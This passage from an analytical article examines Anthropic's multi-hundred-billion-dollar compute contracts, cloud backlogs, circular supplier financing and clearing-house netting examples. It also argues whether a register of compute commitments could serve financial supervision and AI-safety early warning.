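| Broadcom (leases on Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years after each lease starts | Only after a default |
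| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
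| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |

These seven come to about $644 billion. The prospectus also mentions deals that it does not describe.

Contract amounts change quickly. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By late September, Anthropic's draft prospectus listed the value as up to $84.5 billion, and a month later the figure was $120.5 billion.

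### What the sellers report

Cloud companies publish their backlog, which is revenue they have signed contracts for but not yet earned. According to *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026), Microsoft has a backlog of $677 billion, Oracle $664 billion, Amazon's cloud $578 billion and Google's $561 billion. The total is almost $2.5 trillion, although not all of it is for AI.

The companies do not break these totals down by customer. A chart that the market commentator Oguz Erkan circulated on X attributes about 31% to OpenAI and 13% to Anthropic. It puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog at about half, close to what the rating agency S&P estimated in the summer. Oracle's shares fell 9.4% on 4 December after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets.

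Borrowing is also becoming more expensive for smaller providers such as CoreWeave, because yields on AI cloud companies' bonds have been rising, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026).

### Paying for capacity nobody uses

Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic had spent only $95 billion under the Amazon contract by April 2036, it would have to pay Amazon the remaining $15 billion of the minimum. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the September draft, found that about 80% of the spending Anthropic then planned with six partners could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use.

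Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract if Lambda doesn't secure its data centre lease in time. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which covers the previous version of the prospectus, reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in data centre commitments was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and official approvals. The remaining $682 billion or so was firmly committed.

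Some amounts cannot be known in advance. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes 20-year power and data-centre agreements that pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Data-centre developers want such terms because they can borrow from a bank against the tenant's promise.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

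Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, which helps it pay them. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, may invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as computing capacity reaches set milestones. Its investment so far equals 12% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it, and the further investment and the loans could raise that to 44%. Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, according to Capacity. When Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, Nvidia and Microsoft said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

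Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing Broadcom notes that may later convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. This helps Anthropic through a bad quarter, but Broadcom would then be lending to a customer that could not easily pay its rent.

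Critics call these deals circular because some of the money Nvidia puts into AI companies can come back to it as payment for chips. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, Hut 8 is building the Texas data centre for the Lambda contract, and Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda will fill the building with chips it bought from Nvidia and sell the capacity to Anthropic. Nvidia is also an investor in Lambda. Adding up the headline values of the deals would therefore count some of the money twice.

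### Four promises in a loop

Suppose a developer owes a cloud company 100, the cloud company owes a smaller provider 60, and the provider owes a chip maker 50. The chip maker has promised to invest 40 in the developer. If all four promises are in cash and due on the same day, the parties can cancel 40 from each.

| Promise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to cloud company | 100 | 60 |
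| Cloud company to smaller provider | 60 | 20 |
| Smaller provider to chip maker | 50 | 10 |
| Chip maker to developer | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | 90 |

A clearing house could also net the remaining payments. The developer would pay the clearing house 60, and the clearing house would pay 40 to the cloud company and 10 each to the provider and the chip maker.

This would help if a company in the middle failed. Under the original contracts, the chip maker could lose 50 if the provider collapsed. After full netting, the provider is owed 10 and owes nothing, so its failure would cause no loss on these payments, although someone else would still have to run its data centre.

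The developer's failure is much harder to handle. The clearing house would owe the other three companies 60 and receive nothing. When Lehman failed, LCH.Clearnet could sell Lehman's swaps to other banks, but this clearing house would need another developer to take over the compute contract. The other members are all sellers, so none is an obvious buyer.

### When the promises fall due on different dates

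In practice, these payments fall due at different times. Suppose the developer pays the cloud company 10 a year for ten years, and the cloud company pays the provider 12 a year for five years. The provider pays for all its chips in the first year, and the chip maker buys 10 of the developer's shares in each of the first four years.

| Payment | Year 1 | Each of years 2–4 | Year 5 | Each of years 6–10 |
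|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to cloud company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cloud company to smaller provider | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Smaller provider to chip maker | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip maker to developer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount that cancels around the loop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 10 now cancels out around the loop, because the provider owes the chip maker nothing after the first year. In years two to four, a clearing house could still simplify the payments by collecting 10 from the chip maker and 2 from the cloud company and passing 12 to the provider. But those payments are conditional. If the data centre opened a year late, the developer might owe nothing for that year, while the provider might already have paid for its chips.

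Every day, clearing houses net swaps with different payment dates by converting each contract to its current market value. To do that with private compute contracts, they would need a reliable price for a particular cluster in Texas in 2033. The planned futures would not provide one, since they cover standard chips and extend only three years.

Promises of capacity can cancel out only when they cover the same cluster for the same months. If a cloud company rents a cluster from a provider and has promised that cluster to a developer for the same period, the provider can supply the developer directly and the cloud company can keep the difference in price. An hour on a Google chip does not cancel an hour on an Nvidia chip, because the developer may have to rewrite its software to move a job from one to the other.

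The investment is the least dependable offset. An investor would rarely have to buy shares in a company that had just gone bankrupt, so the chip maker's investment of 40 would probably fall through if the developer failed. The clearing house would then owe 40 to the cloud company, 10 to the provider and the full 50 to the chip maker. Its loss would be 100 instead of 60, so the circular part of the deal would reduce its risk only while the developer stayed solvent.

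### How much margin a developer would owe

The margin on compute contracts would be very large. If the market value of Anthropic's $682 billion of firm commitments fell by 20%, and the clearing house collected the loss at once, Anthropic would owe about $136 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines. Discounting the later payments would reduce the amount owed, and not every commitment has a fixed price, but a developer could still run out of cash over contracts it could have paid for month by month. Regulators exempted airlines and manufacturers from clearing their swaps for much the same reason.

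A clearing house for compute would also need enough money to survive the failure of its two biggest members, probably OpenAI and Anthropic. In Erkan's chart, their combined commitments to the four large clouds total $1.1 trillion. If those commitments lost 20% of their value, the clearing house would have to cover a loss of more than $220 billion. It would have to collect much of that from the cloud companies, which would have just lost their biggest customers.

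A replacement buyer is sometimes easy to find. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March for Nscale's site in West Virginia and dropped it in the summer. Anthropic signed a contract for the site's first phase in August. But chips were scarce at the time. A large developer is more likely to fail when demand for AI has fallen or a new method has made training much cheaper, and in either case its competitors would want less capacity too. Erkan argues that if OpenAI failed, Anthropic would have to take over all of OpenAI's reserved capacity, nearly doubling its own commitments.

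### Guarantees and auctions

Suppliers already guarantee some of these contracts privately. Epoch AI describes a company that is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors to buy racks of chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, while the largest guaranteed part pays 5.75%. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease.

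A second deal, worth $63 billion, protects lenders differently. If the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

One advantage of these guarantees over clearing is that Broadcom knows the equipment and may be able to find another user for it. But Andrew Giudici, of the rating agency KBRA, points out that Google's chips are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them. The weakness of the guarantees is that one guarantor backs many loans to the same customer. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere.

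Auctioning computing power might make it easier to replace a failed buyer. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by the exchange operator OneChronos and Auctionomics, the company of the Nobel-winning economist Paul Milgrom, to sell real capacity through combinatorial auctions. In these auctions, a bidder can list several combinations it would accept. A company might bid for 1,000 B200s in June or, at a slightly lower price, for more hours on H100s in July. Software would then find the allocation worth most to the bidders.

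This suits compute better than a market that requires every unit to be identical. If a developer with 30,000 chips failed, an auction could divide the capacity among dozens of smaller users. Kelly Littlepage, who runs OneChronos, expects buyers to see less risk in reserving capacity if they can resell it. But an auction's operator does not have to guarantee the bids, and Salmon doesn't describe a clearing house that would. Selling a few months' use of 30,000 chips is also much easier than finding someone to take on ten years of payments.

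### Compute that is never sold

A company that trains a model on its own chips has no contract for a clearing house to take over, so it has no debt to net and nobody to owe margin to. A conglomerate could make one division rent chips from another, but it would write both sides of the contract, so an official would learn very little from comparing the two records.

SpaceX rents out some of its chips and trains its own models on others. Its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic both there and at the older Colossus. A register of commitments would have listed Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month but nothing about Grok 5. After a contract's initial period, SpaceX could also end it with 90 days' notice and use the chips itself, in which case the register would record only that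 the contract had ended.

How much computing power owners keep for themselves is hard to estimate because the companies' published figures mix different uses. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group's estimate that customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of it on AI services. That puts AI spending at about $56 billion for the quarter, or $224 billion a year at the same rate. Kutler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that large cloud and internet companies will invest $1.019 trillion this year. If what they buy lasts five years on average, this year's purchases will cost them about $204 billion a year, so current AI cloud sales could cover the annual cost of little more than one year's purchases.

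The difference does not measure in-house compute, because some of the new equipment is not running yet, the buildings will last much longer than five years, and the backlogs show that customers have already reserved a lot of the capacity. The unsold share is probably still substantial, since Google and Meta both train large models on their own chips, but these figures are not enough to calculate a percentage.

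The distinction between rented and in-house compute is also becoming less clear. Anthropic now leases some chips directly and houses them in data centres that other companies run for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. A landlord knows how much electricity the building uses, and a leasing company knows how many chips it owns, but neither needs the detailed usage records that a cloud company keeps for billing. Google, meanwhile, rents some of the capacity it sells. Qian reports in *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* that Google has increased its purchases of computing power from other companies to meet demand.

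Compulsory clearing could lead more developers to build data centres instead of renting compute, because they would have to post margin on a ten-year rental contract but not on a data centre they owned. The largest companies could avoid the cost this way, while smaller developers would have to pay it.

### A register of commitments

A government could record these contracts without clearing them. A compliance specialist quoted by Kutler says no law requires companies to report physical purchases of computing power. A register of these contracts could be small, since Financial Express counts hundreds of overlapping deals among Nvidia, Anthropic and their cloud partners, while EU trade repositories receive billions of reports each year.

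Registering private compute contracts would help AI safety mainly by giving early warning. Anthropic says it usually secures capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and developers typically don't know the size of a particular run that far ahead. The Nscale contract covers about 460 megawatts at one site, with the first chips due late in 2027. Even if the site held only H100s, at roughly a kilowatt each, it could perform 10^27 operations in about 64 days at 40% utilisation. The planned chips are two generations newer and should take less time. An official reading the contract's entry in August 2026 would have known that, by early 2028, Anthropic could use the site for a run as large as today's biggest.

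The entry could not show whether Anthropic planned such a run. The company manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", in words quoted by Tom's Hardware. The prospectus suggests that a frontier developer's contracts are better evidence of training than one would expect from the fact that most AI computing goes to running finished models. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

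A financial supervisor would want different details from the same entries, especially who had guaranteed what. Broadcom's guarantees on the two leasing deals could reach about $73 billion, and both depend on Anthropic. Each group of lenders might think it was well protected without knowing how many others relied on the same guarantor, much as each of Archegos's banks saw only its own swaps.

Transformer reports that Rama Cont, one of the economists who modelled the clearing of swaps, sees the main risk in the debt that companies are taking on to build data centres. A clearing house for rental contracts would not reduce that debt. A register could show which loans depended on which contracts if companies had to report both.

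### What public accounts already show

Investors can already learn a good deal from company filings. SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic five months before Anthropic's prospectus became public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that Amazon's quarterly reports describe its investment and loan terms. Now that Anthropic is a public company, it will also have to publish regular accounts.

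But companies write their accounts for shareholders. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft of its S-1, in five later drafts and in the first public version, and filled it in only on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The total still excludes $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements without fixed amounts. Hut 8 announced in July that it had leased its entire Texas campus for 15 years, but did not say that the tenant was Nvidia.

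Outsiders also struggle to match what buyers and sellers report. This table compares Anthropic's own minimums with the amounts implied by Erkan's chart.

| Cloud company | Anthropic's stated minimum | Estimated share of the cloud's backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | About $200 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | About $100 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | About $30 billion |

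The estimate for Microsoft is the size of the original 2025 deal, so the chart may be out of date. Google also sells chips outside its cloud contract, which might explain some of the largest gap. If both parties had to report each contract under a shared code, as EU firms do for derivatives, an official could resolve such differences with a phone call. The code would also have to link contracts in the same chain, or the Texas data centre could be counted three times, as Nvidia's lease, Lambda's chips and Anthropic's capacity.

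The entries would have to stay confidential, but an authority could publish each developer's total commitments without revealing prices or sites. Outsiders would learn the most about OpenAI, whose commitments are probably almost as large as Anthropic's. OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially but does not plan to sell shares this year, so for now outsiders have to rely on its suppliers' accounts and on estimates like Erkan's.
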